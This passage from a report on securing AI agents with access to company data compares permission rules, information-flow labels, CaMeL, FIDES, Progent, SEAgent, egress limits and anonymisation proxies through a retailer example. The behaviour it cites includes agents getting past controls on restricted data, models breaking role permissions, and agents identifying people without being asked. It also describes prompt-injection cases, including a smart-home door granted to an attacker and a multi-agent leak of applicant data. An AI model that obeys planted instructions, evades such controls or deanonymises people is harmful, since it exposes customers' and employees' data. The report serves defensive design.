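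Establishing the purpose is difficult. If the agent declares it, planted text could lead the agent to declare "delivery". The agent's software should therefore set the purpose, for example from the channel or a menu the employee uses, before the agent reads anything untrusted. The retailer could approximate this with ordinary database features by creating one role per purpose and choosing the role when the session starts. Purposes also need to be narrow, because "customer service" would allow nearly everything, but a list of 200 would be so tedious that employees would pick whichever one worked.

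### Can the model apply the rules itself?

A much simpler approach is to describe the rules to the model and let it decide what each employee may see. Fei and Yang tested this for role-based rules. They took 53 databases from three existing SQL-writing benchmarks, had a language model propose realistic roles for each, and had people screen the results. This produced 21,502 question-role pairs. The model under test received the question, the database's structure and the role's permissions, and had to write a permitted query or refuse.

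The table shows how often four of the models broke the rules. Spider is the easiest of the three tests, and LiveSQLBench, which imitates company workloads and includes changes to data, is the hardest.

| Model | Spider | BIRD | LiveSQLBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.6% | 10.5% | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 13.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning version | 2.1% | 8.8% | 26.8% |
| Snowflake-R1-7b | 48.7% | 65.1% | 82.0% |

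These rates overstate how much data would leak. Fei and Yang also count a violation when the model should have refused but wrote a query that used only permitted columns. Such a query gives a wrong or irrelevant answer but discloses nothing forbidden. For GPT-5-mini on BIRD, where they give a breakdown, only about a third of the violations were attempts to read real columns that the role could not see, which is still roughly one question in 22. The models date from 2025, and newer ones probably do better.

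The usual remedies didn't work reliably. Fei and Yang removed the forbidden tables and columns from the description the model received, but models guessed the names of hidden columns or used the wrong columns instead of refusing. GPT-5-mini's violation rate on BIRD rose from 12.7% to 26.8%. Training one small open model on examples cut its violation rate on Spider from 50% to 6%, but the model then wrongly refused 20% of all requests. Adding worked examples to the prompt helped some models and made others worse.

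A second model can check whether the first one's query stays within the user's permissions. When Klisura, Khoury and colleagues tested this in *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025), it raised the share of forbidden requests that GPT-4o-mini refused on the BIRD benchmark from 76% to 95%. The check did not help in every case, and longer and more complex policies made every system less reliable, which is a bad sign for companies with many roles. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) reports a similar limit for models trained to recognise roles, the best of which reached about 90% accuracy. They rejected outsiders almost every time but caught only about 70% of subtler mismatches.

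To score these tests, Fei and Yang used ordinary software to determine which queries the rules allowed, as did Klisura and colleagues. The software lists the tables and columns in a query and compares them with the role's permissions. A database makes the same comparison every time it runs a query. This check is exact and takes very little computation, and persuasive text can't change the result, so there is little reason to have a model do it instead.

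Christodorescu and colleagues argue against relying on the model by comparing it with a protection in computer hardware. Processors can mark an area of memory so that nothing in it can run as a program, and other defences depend on this working every time. A company can't prove that a language model will always apply a rule, so other protections shouldn't depend on it.

The model still needs information about the access rules. Fei and Yang point out that when a database blocks a forbidden query, the data stays safe but the employee is left with an error message. A model with this information can explain the refusal or find a permitted way to answer. If it gets the rules wrong, the database still blocks the forbidden query.

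### Is an agent with narrow access still useful?

The main objection to limiting access this way is that an agent is valuable because it can look where nobody thought to look. In the kettle example, the explanation was in a warehouse thread, and an administrator listing channels for the support team might well have left the warehouse out. With the settings above, the agent would have found that kettle refunds rose and that customers complained about lids, but not that one batch was faulty.

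That would still be a good answer, because the support lead could ask the warehouse about the lids and have the rest within the hour, without 40 people learning who was on sick leave. When companies ban agents from production data after reading about one that deleted a database, Wove says, an engineer often has to query the database directly instead. Wove estimates that the customer then waits between 45 minutes and four hours for an answer, depending on when the engineer is free. An agent with narrow access answers such questions less well than one that can read everything, but quite well compared with how companies answered them before.

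It is harder to know in advance which permissions an agent will need than which ones a phone app will need. A phone app has a fixed set of functions, so its developer can list the permissions beforehand, but an agent's task isn't known until a user types it. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user asking an agent to post a comment on one issue in a software project. The agent needs permission only to open that page and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs different permissions.

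To change an agent's permissions during a task, software could clear the agent's context and work out the permissions again, which is safe but discards the work so far. It could instead adjust them without clearing the context, but text from outsiders in that context may influence which permissions are chosen. Christodorescu and colleagues want formal languages for permissions, so that software can calculate how each added permission changes the agent's total access. They present this as an open research problem.

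The retailer's agent would have no reason to search the warehouse channel until it read the notes about lids, halfway through the kettle question. By then it would have read text that any customer could have written, so a request for more access might come from the agent's reasoning or from an attacker. The retailer could have the software, not the model, show the support lead exactly what the agent wants, such as a search for "kettle" in the warehouse channel between September and November. If the support lead is allowed to read that channel and agrees, the agent would have the extra access until the session ends. People can judge a rare request for one named channel, though they tire of approving every query.

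Over time, the retailer could use the log of refused queries to find limits that are too tight. If the agent requests access to the warehouse channel every week and the support lead always agrees, the administrator can add the channel to the list. If nobody has needed customers' addresses in six months, there is no reason to grant access to them.

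## Can data be kept from leaving after the agent has read it?

Even an agent with narrow permissions has to read some confidential material to do its job, and permission to read a message doesn't determine where its contents may go next. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) compares access control to a gate because it allows or denies the agent's request for a resource but has no effect on what happens afterwards.

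Suppose the retailer lets its agent read the product channel and email the kettle's manufacturer about faulty goods. Each permission is sensible on its own, but a buyer has mentioned in the channel that the retailer plans to drop the manufacturer in January, and the agent could pass that on. Of the three conditions for theft, the retailer can control only the way to send data out. Restricting that doesn't keep the data from the model's provider, which has already received it by then.

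### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control tracks data after the agent has read it. Software labels each piece of data, gives anything derived from that data the strictest label among its sources, and checks the label before each outgoing action. Lahjouji and Colaco recommend it to anyone who can adopt only one advanced protection. It is the only mechanism in their survey that covers both leaks from combining separate facts and leaks that build up across sessions.

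A label can simply list who may read the data. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe how such lists combine. If the agent derives z from x and y, only people who may read both x and y may read z:

R(z) = R(x) ∩ R(y)

Before each outgoing action, the software checks the recipients against this list, so the audience rule covers the agent's emails and web requests as well as its reply.

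In the retailer's case, the October refund counts are labeled "staff and manufacturer", because the retailer shares those figures with the manufacturer. The buyer's message is labeled "staff". The support lead asks the agent to email the manufacturer a summary of the kettle problem, and the agent reads both the counts and the message. The summary is therefore labeled "staff", and the software blocks the email, even if the summary never mentions January. As under the audience rule, the label depends on every source the agent has read. If the agent starts again with only the refund counts in its context, the email can go out.

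The check works the same way no matter why the agent sends the data, whether because of a planted instruction, an over-helpful summary or a mix-up between two channels. If Shane Mac's bank report had carried a label naming him as its only reader, the check would have kept it out of his company's Slack.

Another kind of label records whether an outsider could have written the data. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted text counts as untrusted, so once the agent has read a customer's return note, the software treats the agent's later decisions as untrusted. It can then refuse consequential actions, such as opening an enquiry with the courier. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) point out in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* that checking recipients doesn't by itself stop planted instructions from influencing the agent, though it limits what those instructions can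 achieve.

A company can combine the two checks more or less strictly. Kolluri and colleagues let an agent send data if the recipients may read it, or if only trusted text influenced the decision to send it, since the user then presumably meant to send it. This stops an attacker but not an honest mistake. The support lead asked for an email to the manufacturer without knowing that the agent had read the buyer's message. For confidential material, the retailer would need the stricter rule that recipients must always be on the list.

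### Planning without seeing the data

Simple labelling quickly becomes too restrictive, because one note from a customer makes the agent's whole context untrusted. In 2023, Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern to avoid this. One model plans the work and can use tools but is never given untrusted text, which is read by a second model that has no tools.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, puts this pattern into practice. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain that its planning model writes a short program from the user's request alone. For a summary of the kettle complaints, the program might be:

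```python
notes = read_return_notes(product="kettle", month="2026-10")
summary = reader_model("Summarise the complaints", notes)
post_reply(thread, summary)
```

The planning model handles `notes` and `summary` only by name and never receives their contents, so text planted in a note can spoil the summary but can't add a step that emails the customer list to a stranger. CaMeL also tracks where each value came from and can check it against a policy before a tool receives it. CaMeL relies on the user, the planning model and the tools being trustworthy. Christodorescu and colleagues add that such designs need tools with a clear meaning, such as "send email". A rule about raw clicks on a screen would make little sense.

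An attacker can also exploit a fixed plan by changing the values it uses. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, tested CaMeL in a simulated smart home. The owner asked the agent to give a daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. Planted text in the message supplied an attacker's ID, so the agent gave the attacker access while following its plan exactly. A policy that accepts IDs only from trusted sources would have stopped this, but it would probably have blocked the owner's legitimate request too.

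Peters-Gill and colleagues found another gap that appears when several agents work together. They planted an instruction in a database of job applicants, then asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of the applicants. The coordinator safely handled the database text as data, but then included it in a request to a second agent. The second agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address, even though each agent was running CaMeL correctly. The fix was to pass instructions and data between agents separately.

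FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft in 2025, is more flexible than CaMeL. It hides from the planning model only those values that would make the context's label stricter. The planning model can still read a hidden value, but the context then takes on the stricter label, which limits what the agent may do next. It can also have the other model answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no. The retailer's agent could use this to check whether most complaints concern the lid. A planted note might make the answer wrong, but a yes or no can't carry an instruction.

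Costa and colleagues prove a guarantee that covers data the agent sends directly, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choices. If the agent opens a courier enquiry only when a customer reports an injury, the courier may work out why an enquiry has arrived, even if its text contains nothing confidential. Preventing such inferences would mean blocking most outside actions after the agent had read anything secret. The guarantee also depends on correct labels.

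### Rules on tool calls

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks each tool call an agent makes against a list of rules, without changing the agent's design. A language model writes the initial rules from the user's request. For the kettle question, the rules might let the agent count refunds and post in one thread. Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. As the agent learns more, the model may propose new rules, and a solver, a program that reasons about logical formulas, compares them with the old ones. If the new rules permit nothing extra, they take effect at once. Otherwise they need approval, so planted text can't silently widen the agent's access.

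Progent checks which tool the agent calls and with what arguments, but it doesn't track where the contents of those arguments came from. One example rule fixes the recipient of a Slack message but allows any text in it. If a similar rule allowed emails to the manufacturer's address, the email about January would go out. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also notes that the guarantee is only as good as the rules, and that Progent doesn't defend against attacks on the agent's written answers.

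SEAgent, built by Ji and colleagues, uses mandatory access control, in which fixed rules apply whatever the agent decides. Someone labels each tool and document store in advance, for example by whether it returns personal data, whether outsiders can influence its results and how much harm it could do. The software records which tool's output reached which agent and looks for forbidden paths. One rule stops the agent from sending email after it has used a tool that returns highly sensitive personal data. Another blocks risky changes after the agent has read unfiltered outside content.

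These labels apply to tools, not to individual messages, which makes them easier to maintain but less precise. The retailer's chat search would have the same label whether it returned a post about the office party or one about redundancies. Unlike Progent, SEAgent also allows any action that matches no rule by default, so a forgotten rule could let data out.

### What the protection costs

Most published tests of these systems use AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data. The rows below come from different models and test versions, so they can't be used to rank the systems.

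| System and test | Successful attacks, without and with it | Effect on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL with the fix for several agents (2026) | 12.9%, then 0.0% | Some loss, modest with the strongest models |
| CaMeL, retest on new cases (November 2026) | 17.5%, then 2.5% | 27.5% of tasks completed |
| FIDES (2025) | 152 attacks, then none | Slack tasks completed fell from 93.3% to 47.6%, office tasks from 75.0% to 59.0% |
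| Progent (2025, since revised) | 39.9%, then 1.0% | Little change |
| SEAgent (2026) | 39.1%, then 0% | On a separate test, correct tool calls fell from 73.0% to 68.3% |

In the FIDES test, label checks alone stopped every attack, even on an ordinary agent that hid nothing from its planning model. Hiding data made the protected agent more useful. With checks on, the ordinary agent completed 20.0% of Slack tasks and FIDES completed 47.6%. The ordinary agent did better on travel tasks, though, at 73% against 41%, partly because the rules allowed many travel tools even after the agent had read untrusted text. The checks were supposed to block some of the lost tasks. In many banking tasks, for example, the agent had to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is what an attacker would want it to do.

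These 2025 results used GPT-4o, and stronger models cope better with hidden data. Using OpenAI's o1 raised FIDES's score in travel tasks from 41% to 68%. In 2026, Kolluri and colleagues told their agent about the labels and rules so that it could plan around them. With o3-mini and no human approvals, their agent completed 59.1% of tasks, compared with 50.1% for FIDES. An ordinary agent that had to stop before every consequential action completed 24.3%. Kolluri and colleagues argue that this last figure is the fair comparison, because a careful company wouldn't let an unprotected agent act without approval. Their argument is reasonable for tasks like sending emails or changing records, but less so for questions that only need reading and a reply.

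The November 2026 retest in *The Devil is in the Context* shows how much results depend on the choice of attacks. A recent model with no added defence resisted every attack in cases selected from the original benchmark, but attacks succeeded in 17.5% of newly written cases. CaMeL cut this to 2.5% but completed only 27.5% of tasks, while PromptArmor, which uses another model to look for attacks, allowed 7.5% and completed 90%. All these rates would fit a set of 40 cases, so the gap between 2.5% and 7.5% may be the difference between one successful attack and three. Many companies would choose PromptArmor based on these numbers, but it can miss an attack nobody anticipated, while CaMeL's protection of the plan doesn't depend on recognising attacks.

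Progent's 1.0% is the success rate with a careless user who approves every request for wider access. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each such request, no attack succeeded. On another benchmark, ASB, Progent cut the success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%, and most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled legitimate ones. Progent looks the easiest of the four to add to an existing agent because it sits between the agent and its tools, but the retailer would also need a check on what the messages contain.

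SEAgent's main drawback is delay. With its memory feature on, tasks that needed one tool took 5.8 seconds instead of 1.8 and used about a third more text, though this overhead shrank in longer conversations. It also wrongly blocked two tasks in a reworked version of the test, both times because the agent had consulted Wikipedia before creating a record or an appointment.

### Limiting where data can go

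Egress control limits which outside addresses the agent's software can contact, regardless of what it sends. It is cruder than labelling but much easier to set up. Claude Tag controls egress with the same Agent Proxy that attaches credentials to requests. Anthropic says the proxy checks each request from the sandbox against three layers of permissions and blocks it if none allows the destination. The proxy carries only web traffic, so the agent can't connect directly to a PostgreSQL database, even at an allowed address, and needs a web-based connector instead.

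By default, a new environment can reach a documented set of software package registries and developer sites, which may be more access than an administrator expects. Administrators can choose a stricter level, such as "None". The proxy's rules don't apply to web search, because it runs on Anthropic's own servers, so the agent can quote a page that a search returned even when the proxy blocks it from opening that page.

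An egress list can't prevent a leak through an address it permits. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives email as an example. If the company allows email, planted text can make the agent send sensitive data in a message that looks normal. Similarly, if the list permits a site that accepts uploads, the agent can upload a customer list there as easily as code. The attacks on Copilot and Agentforce both sent data through addresses on an approved list.

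The retailer can make a permitted destination safer by limiting what it accepts. Its agent needs to ask the courier about parcels, so the connector could accept only a parcel number and one of five fixed questions. Even a careless or manipulated agent could then tell the courier very little. The manufacturer's email address needs a label check instead, because explaining a fault requires free text.

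Controls also have to hold when the agent keeps trying to get past them. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI agents shrugged off stop warnings and grabbed restricted data* that agents with limited safeguards got past a control on restricted data in 107 of 120 runs in tests by the security lab Irregular.

### When a person approves what goes out

Some decisions need a person because no rule can anticipate them. For example, the retailer may want to tell the manufacturer about January after all, perhaps to negotiate a better price. Labels can reduce how often the agent has to ask a person for approval. On AgentDojo with o3-mini, an ordinary agent needed 48.2 approvals on average across the tasks it completed. Label checks cut this to 32.4, and FIDES cut it to 18.8, with similar numbers of tasks completed. In the Progent tests, 6% of rule changes needed approval.

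What the person approves also matters. Kolluri and colleagues describe an email listing ten tasks, each requiring a consequential action. If the agent treats the email as untrusted text, the user has to approve all ten actions. The user can instead vouch for the email once, and the agent then carries out every task. This saves time, but the user has to read the whole email in case somebody has added an eleventh. Kolluri and colleagues deliberately offer no similar shortcut for confidentiality. Whether a secret may be sent usually depends on the occasion, so the user has to approve each message separately.

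Approval fails if the agent decides when to ask or what to show, as it did in Cyberhaven's experiment. The retailer's agent might ask, "Shall I send the manufacturer the kettle summary?", and the support lead would agree without learning that the summary mentions January. In the design by Kolluri and colleagues, the label check triggers the request, so an attacker can't prevent it by manipulating the agent. They don't settle how to stop an attacker from manipulating what the person sees, but suggest showing labels and sources that the attacker can't alter.

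For the retailer, the request should therefore show the recipient and the restricted sources as well as the outgoing text, because the text alone can look harmless, like the date in Bob's email. A line reading "draws on a staff-only message from the product channel" would give the support lead a reason to look again.

SEAgent shows the user the path the data took and a short description of the risk, and blocks the action by default. But it also lets the user allow the same pattern permanently. That helps with a weekly report to the accountant, but a tired user could turn a single exception into a standing rule with one click. The retailer could reserve that option for an administrator.

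### When nearly everything becomes restricted

Labels only get stricter as an agent combines data, so after enough work nearly everything it produces is off limits to nearly everyone. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) call this label creep in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. They simulated groups of agents on thousands of random tasks, without real language models. They measured lost usefulness as the share of tool calls made under a sensitive label, although a real system would still permit some of those calls.

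How much labels spread depended on how the agents were connected. When every message passed through one coordinator, the coordinator picked up every label and spread it. Linking agents directly reduced the spread, as did adding more agents, but both gave the company more links to monitor. If every agent can contact every other, five agents have 10 links and 20 agents have 190. Giving the sensitive tools only to particular agents reduced the spread in every arrangement. The retailer could, for instance, keep personnel records with an agent that never handles refunds. But labels still spread in the best arrangement Gregory and colleagues could construct, and they conclude that a company also needs safe ways to lower a label.

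Some proposals try to keep labels from spreading. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), a helper agent reads untrusted text and returns a sealed result. The main agent can't read this result without taking on the result's label. Unlike the reading model in the dual LLM pattern, the helper can use tools, within the limits set by its own label. *APPA* (2026) keeps a separate label for each branch of the work, so one branch's restrictions don't carry over to the others. It can also handle tools that nobody has labelled yet.

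Others try to work out which sources influenced an answer. Costa and colleagues describe a method that identifies the influential messages and has the model rewrite its answer from those alone, which can justify a less strict label. *GIF* (2026) estimates the influence of each labelled word or word fragment, then has a language model allow or deny the action. Such a method could let the email go out if it correctly found that the buyer's message had no effect on the kettle summary, but if it missed a subtle influence, the email would leak the secret.

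The remaining option is to lower the data's label deliberately, which is called declassification. FlowSeal, described in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), checks labels and recipients in ordinary code, but when the recipient is unknown it uses a model to judge whether the content is safe to release. The model outputs only one word, because an explanation might reveal some of the content. Relying on the model's judgement brings back the uncertainty that labels were meant to remove. The design in *Agent libOS* (2026) is more cautious because a model's judgement can block a release or send it for review, but can never approve one.

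*Agent libOS* also cites earlier work that sorts release rules by what may be released, who may release it, and where and when. The retailer could use these categories to write a rule that lets the returns manager send each manufacturer the monthly refund counts for its own products. A fixed database query should produce the counts, because a model writing them up could include other data it had read. Once the manufacturer has the figures, the retailer's labels no longer control what happens to them.

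## Do anonymisation proxies protect the people in the data?

An anonymisation proxy sits between the company's systems and the model, and removes or replaces identifying details before the model reads them. Labels and checks on outgoing data, by contrast, act only after the model's provider has received the real names and addresses. With a proxy, the retailer's agent could analyse October's refunds without receiving any customer's name. Whether this protects the customers depends on how many identifiers the proxy finds and how much the remaining text reveals about them.

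### From the database to the reply

When the agent queries the refunds table, the proxy intercepts the result and looks for identifying details. Column rules are the most reliable way to find them. If an administrator has marked a column as containing email addresses, the proxy replaces everything in it. Salesforce's *LLM Data Masking* describes this kind of rule and also pattern matching, which finds details with a fixed format, such as card numbers.

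Names in free text have no fixed format, so software has to recognise them from the words around them. Microsoft's Presidio, a widely used open-source tool, combines patterns with a small language-processing model that looks for names. According to *Hardening x402* (2026), each part of Presidio scores its findings, and Presidio ignores any that score below a threshold the company chooses. The scores are rough weights, so a threshold of 0.8 doesn't mean that 80% of the findings are right. Some newer proxies use a larger language model to find names.

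The proxy then swaps each detail for a stand-in and records the pair in a lookup table that the model can't read. For one refund record and one message from the warehouse thread, the result might look like this:

| | Before the proxy | After the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Aoife Brennan | PERSON_17 |
| Email | aoife.brennan@example.com | EMAIL_17 |
| Product | Kettle | Kettle |
| Refund date | 14 October 2026 | 14 October 2026 |
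| Return note | "Lid fell off and I burned my hand. Ring me on 085 555 0142. I run the bakery across from your warehouse. Aoife" | "Lid fell off and I burned my hand. Ring me on PHONE_9. I run the bakery across from your warehouse. PERSON_17" |
| Chat message | "Maeve is off sick until the 20th, so nobody checked Tuesday's kettles." | "PERSON_31 is off sick until the 20th, so nobody checked Tuesday's kettles." |

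The proxy replaces the customer's name with the same stand-in in the name column and at the end of the note. It can do this by searching the note for names from the same record, which is easier than detecting an unknown name.

The model might reply that PERSON_17 reported a burn and wants a call on PHONE_9. The proxy replaces both stand-ins with the real values before the reply appears. In the retailer's channel, this would show the customer's name and number to all 40 members. A proxy that restores every value therefore hides the data from the model's provider but not from colleagues. The retailer could instead restore real values only in a private message to the support lead.

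Some tools need real values. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* describes an agent that copies customer contacts from a spreadsheet into Salesforce. The software around the model replaces names, phone numbers and email addresses with placeholders as they leave the spreadsheet, then restores them as they enter Salesforce. The model directs the transfer without seeing the real values.

If a proxy restores real values in every tool call, an attacker could plant text instructing the agent to email PHONE_9 to a stranger, and the proxy would fill in the real number. Ready Tensor's *Securing AI Agent Pipelines* describes a design that prevents this by restoring values only in approved tool fields. An email tool, for example, may receive real addresses in its "to" and "cc" fields but no real values in the message itself. The real value is in memory only while the tool runs, typically for about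 50 milliseconds, and the proxy scans the tool's result for personal data before the model sees it.

### What the agent can still analyse

The choice of stand-in determines which questions the agent can answer:

| Replacement | "Aoife Brennan" becomes | What the agent can still do | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Nothing | Count refunds by product or month | Whether two notes come from the same customer, and sometimes who did what in a sentence |
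| Masking | NAME | See that the text mentions a person | Whether two masked names belong to the same person |
| Consistent tokens | PERSON_17 | Count repeat customers, match refunds to orders, follow a conversation | Anything that depends on the value itself, such as a region taken from a postcode |
| Synthetic values | Niamh Doyle | The same as with tokens, if the proxy always uses the same false name, in text that reads naturally | The true value, with a risk that somebody mistakes the false one for real |

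For the October question, the agent could still count the refunds if the customers' personal details were deleted. To spot repeat customers, it needs a consistent placeholder for each person, and the retailer has to decide how long those placeholders stay the same. Salesforce's *Explore Large Language Model Data Masking* describes numbering people in the order they appear in a prompt. If the numbering restarts with each prompt, the agent can't tell whether October's first customer also complained in September. Permanent placeholders solve this, but they let anyone who reads the logs build up a history of the customer labelled PERSON_17.

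A keyed hash also gives each value a stable stand-in, and the retailer doesn't have to store a table of pairs. A salted hash mixes a random string into each value first, and Chalmers explains that records then match only where the same value has received the same salt. A separate salt for each customer preserves that customer's history, but if the same email address appears under two customer numbers, the agent will see two different people. Chalmers also notes that hashed data generally remains personal data under EU law.

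Synthetic values suit language models because the text looks ordinary, but not every tool can produce them. Presidio can delete, hash or number what it finds, but according to *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026), it can't generate realistic false values that stay consistent. Synthetic values are also harder to spot than tokens when the proxy fails to restore the originals. If the support lead sees "PERSON_17", they know something went wrong, but they could mistake a leftover "Niamh Doyle" for a real customer.

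Every method can remove something the agent needs. In one example from Salesforce's training page, a user asks for help downloading the Amazon app, the software masks "Amazon" as a company name, and the model can't tell which app the user means. In another, a user asks for a summary of a sales order, and the software masks the ten-digit order number because it looks like an American phone number. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) measured the same problem in tutoring transcripts, where Presidio caught about 75% of the identifiers, but only 25% of what it flagged was an identifier. Language models given an explanation of the mathematical context found about as many identifiers with up to 90% fewer false alarms. The retailer's order numbers and product codes could easily cause similar mistakes.

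Salesforce has switched masking off for its Agentforce agents but kept it for simpler features such as suggested replies. It says masking slowed agents down and interfered with their planning, and that many customers reported less accurate answers. For instance, an agent asked to find accounts similar to a given one needs the details of that account. Salesforce relies instead on access controls and on agreements that bar model providers from keeping the data. It published no measurements, but it had promoted masking as a safety feature, so its decision to drop masking for agents is fairly strong evidence that masking did reduce accuracy.

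### How many identifiers does a proxy find?

Researchers usually report a detection tool's recall, the share of real identifiers that it finds, and its precision, the share of its findings that are real identifiers. The F1 score combines the two and is high only if both are high. Recall matters more for privacy because every identifier the proxy misses reaches the model.

*REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) compared five detectors on 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages. It also measured recall separately for the most sensitive details, including health, religion, criminal offences and dates of birth.

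| Detector | F1 | Recall on the most sensitive details |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 0.195 | 0.07 |
| GLiNER | 0.320 | 0.42 |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 0.512 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.597 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.636 | 0.77 |

The ranking is more useful than the scores, which understate how much these tools would conceal. Vats and colleagues used 51 types of detail and counted a detection only if the tool also named the right type, but a proxy that mistakes a passport number for a tax number still hides it. The gap between Presidio and the language models is too large for this to explain. Partial mentions, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of a number, are common in chat channels. Presidio found only 2% of them, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 84%.

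*PIIBench* (2026) suggests that Presidio's low score isn't limited to one test. It combined several existing datasets and counted a detection as correct only if both the text and the type matched exactly. Presidio scored an F1 of 0.14, the highest of the eight systems tested, none of which was a large general-purpose language model. Presidio found none of the 23 credit card numbers.

The same tool can perform very differently on different kinds of text. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, released in April 2026, is a small model that a company can run on its own machines. OpenAI (2026) reports in its model card that the filter found 98% of identifying text on a standard benchmark. In a separate test with short synthetic examples, it found 86% of details when a phrase such as "my home number is" came before them, and 58% when they appeared alone. For phone numbers, the share fell from 92% to 32%. The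 filter is therefore much more likely to miss a bare phone number at the end of a customer's return note than the benchmark suggests.

Detectors work much better when they are trained on the kind of text they will handle. On a set of legal and medical questions, OpenAI raised the filter's F1 from 0.55 to 0.96 by training it on a tenth of the available examples. In *CAPID* (2026), similar training raised the F1 of a small open model from 0.48 to 0.96. Specialised detectors are also improving without such training. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (October 2026) reports that its detector had the highest recall in 11 of 14 comparisons with detectors from NVIDIA, Fastino and OpenAI, although this count uses only one of the paper's two sets of labels. The retailer would learn more by marking the identifiers in a few hundred of its own messages and counting how many the proxy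 finds than from these published results.

Even very good recall leaves gaps in long threads. If a proxy catches each identifier with probability r, and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of n identifiers gets through is

1 − rⁿ

With 95% recall, a thread containing 20 identifiers has a 64% chance of exposing at least one. With 99% recall, the chance is 18%. An agent that reads ten such threads to answer one question has an 87% chance of seeing at least one of the 200 identifiers, even with 99% recall.

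In practice the misses aren't independent. A tool that doesn't recognise "Maeve" as a name will probably miss it in every message. Fewer threads then leak than the formula predicts, but the leaks repeatedly expose the same people. OpenAI says its filter tends to miss uncommon names, regional naming conventions and initials, so the protection may be weakest for employees and customers with less common names.

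Consistent tokens make it more damaging when the proxy misses a name. If one message contains both "Aoife" and EMAIL_17, anyone who reads it can attach her name to every other record with that token.

### Recognising people from what remains

Even a proxy that catches every name, number and address can leave people identifiable. The return note still describes the customer as the person who runs the bakery across from the warehouse, and everyone who works at the warehouse knows who that is. Colleagues can also identify the person in the chat message, because they know who normally checks deliveries.

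Strangers need outside information to identify people in anonymised data, and there is usually plenty. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites the classic finding that postcode, date of birth and sex together uniquely identify 87% of Americans. Until recently, using such clues took a skilled investigator or specially written software, but language models with web search can now do it cheaply.

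Much of the recent evidence comes from interviews that Anthropic published after removing identifying details. Tianshi Li's *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) identified six of the 24 scientists whose interviews mentioned specific projects, using an ordinary agent with web search to compare their descriptions of the projects with published papers. Lermen and colleagues identified nine out of 33. They judged the matches by hand because nobody outside Anthropic has the true names.

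Lermen and colleagues also tested an agent on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News whose identities were known because they had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave the agent a summary of each user's posts. It correctly named 226 of the users, or 67%, and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. These users had never tried to hide their identities, so they were easier to find than most people. In a related attack that matched profiles in bulk, the researchers had a model extract interests, demographic details, accidental disclosures and writing style, the last of which a name detector leaves unchanged.

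Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tested how much a proxy's usual methods help against such searches. They generated 822 interviews about work, based on public information about real people, and had agents try to name the person behind each one. The best models succeeded in about 48% of cases. Wen and Li then applied several protections to 143 interviews in which at least one model had succeeded:

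| Protection | Average success across 12 model set-ups |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original redaction | 75.1% |
| Presidio | 62.0% |
| Presidio, then paraphrasing | 45.9% |
| Removing passages that a model trained on earlier attacks had marked | 35.1% |
| Replacing identifying details with plausible false ones | 34.2% |
| Telling the agent not to identify anyone | 21.6% |

After Presidio processed the interviews, at least one model could still name the person in 85.3% of them. Presidio had changed only 0.42% of the characters, because the clues were in ordinary phrases that combined a job, a project and a length of time. False details worked much better, but some models attributed the contradictions to transcription errors and still named the right person.

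The instruction not to identify anyone has the best result in the table, but it mainly changed what the agents wrote. In 37% of the cases where an agent withheld the name, it had already found the name in its search results. An attacker can also leave the instruction out.

Blocking web search doesn't remove the risk either. Using only what they had learned in training, three models named 15–28% of the people. But all of these people had published a good deal about themselves, and Wen and Li warn against reading the rates as estimates for the whole population. A stranger would find it far harder to identify a customer whose only trace is a note about a kettle lid.

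An agent may also identify people without being asked to. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave agents two small tables, one anonymised and one with customer identifiers. Exactly one person appeared in both, and the clues for matching their records included how often each customer claimed refunds. In one scenario, the user asked only whether customers who write reviews also spend more. Depending on the type of clue, Claude 4.5 linked that person's two records in 70–80% of such harmless tasks and GPT-5 in 0–25%.

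Each table had only ten rows, which made a match easier to find than it would be among thousands of customers, but the retailer faces a similar risk. If its agent can read both tokenised refunds and public reviews signed with real names, an ordinary question about unhappy customers could lead it to work out who PERSON_17 is. A privacy instruction cut Claude 4.5's identification rate in the harmless tasks from 77% to 7% and slightly reduced the work it completed. When the user asked about a particular person, the instruction also cut Claude's score on the legitimate part of the task from 0.99 to 0.45.

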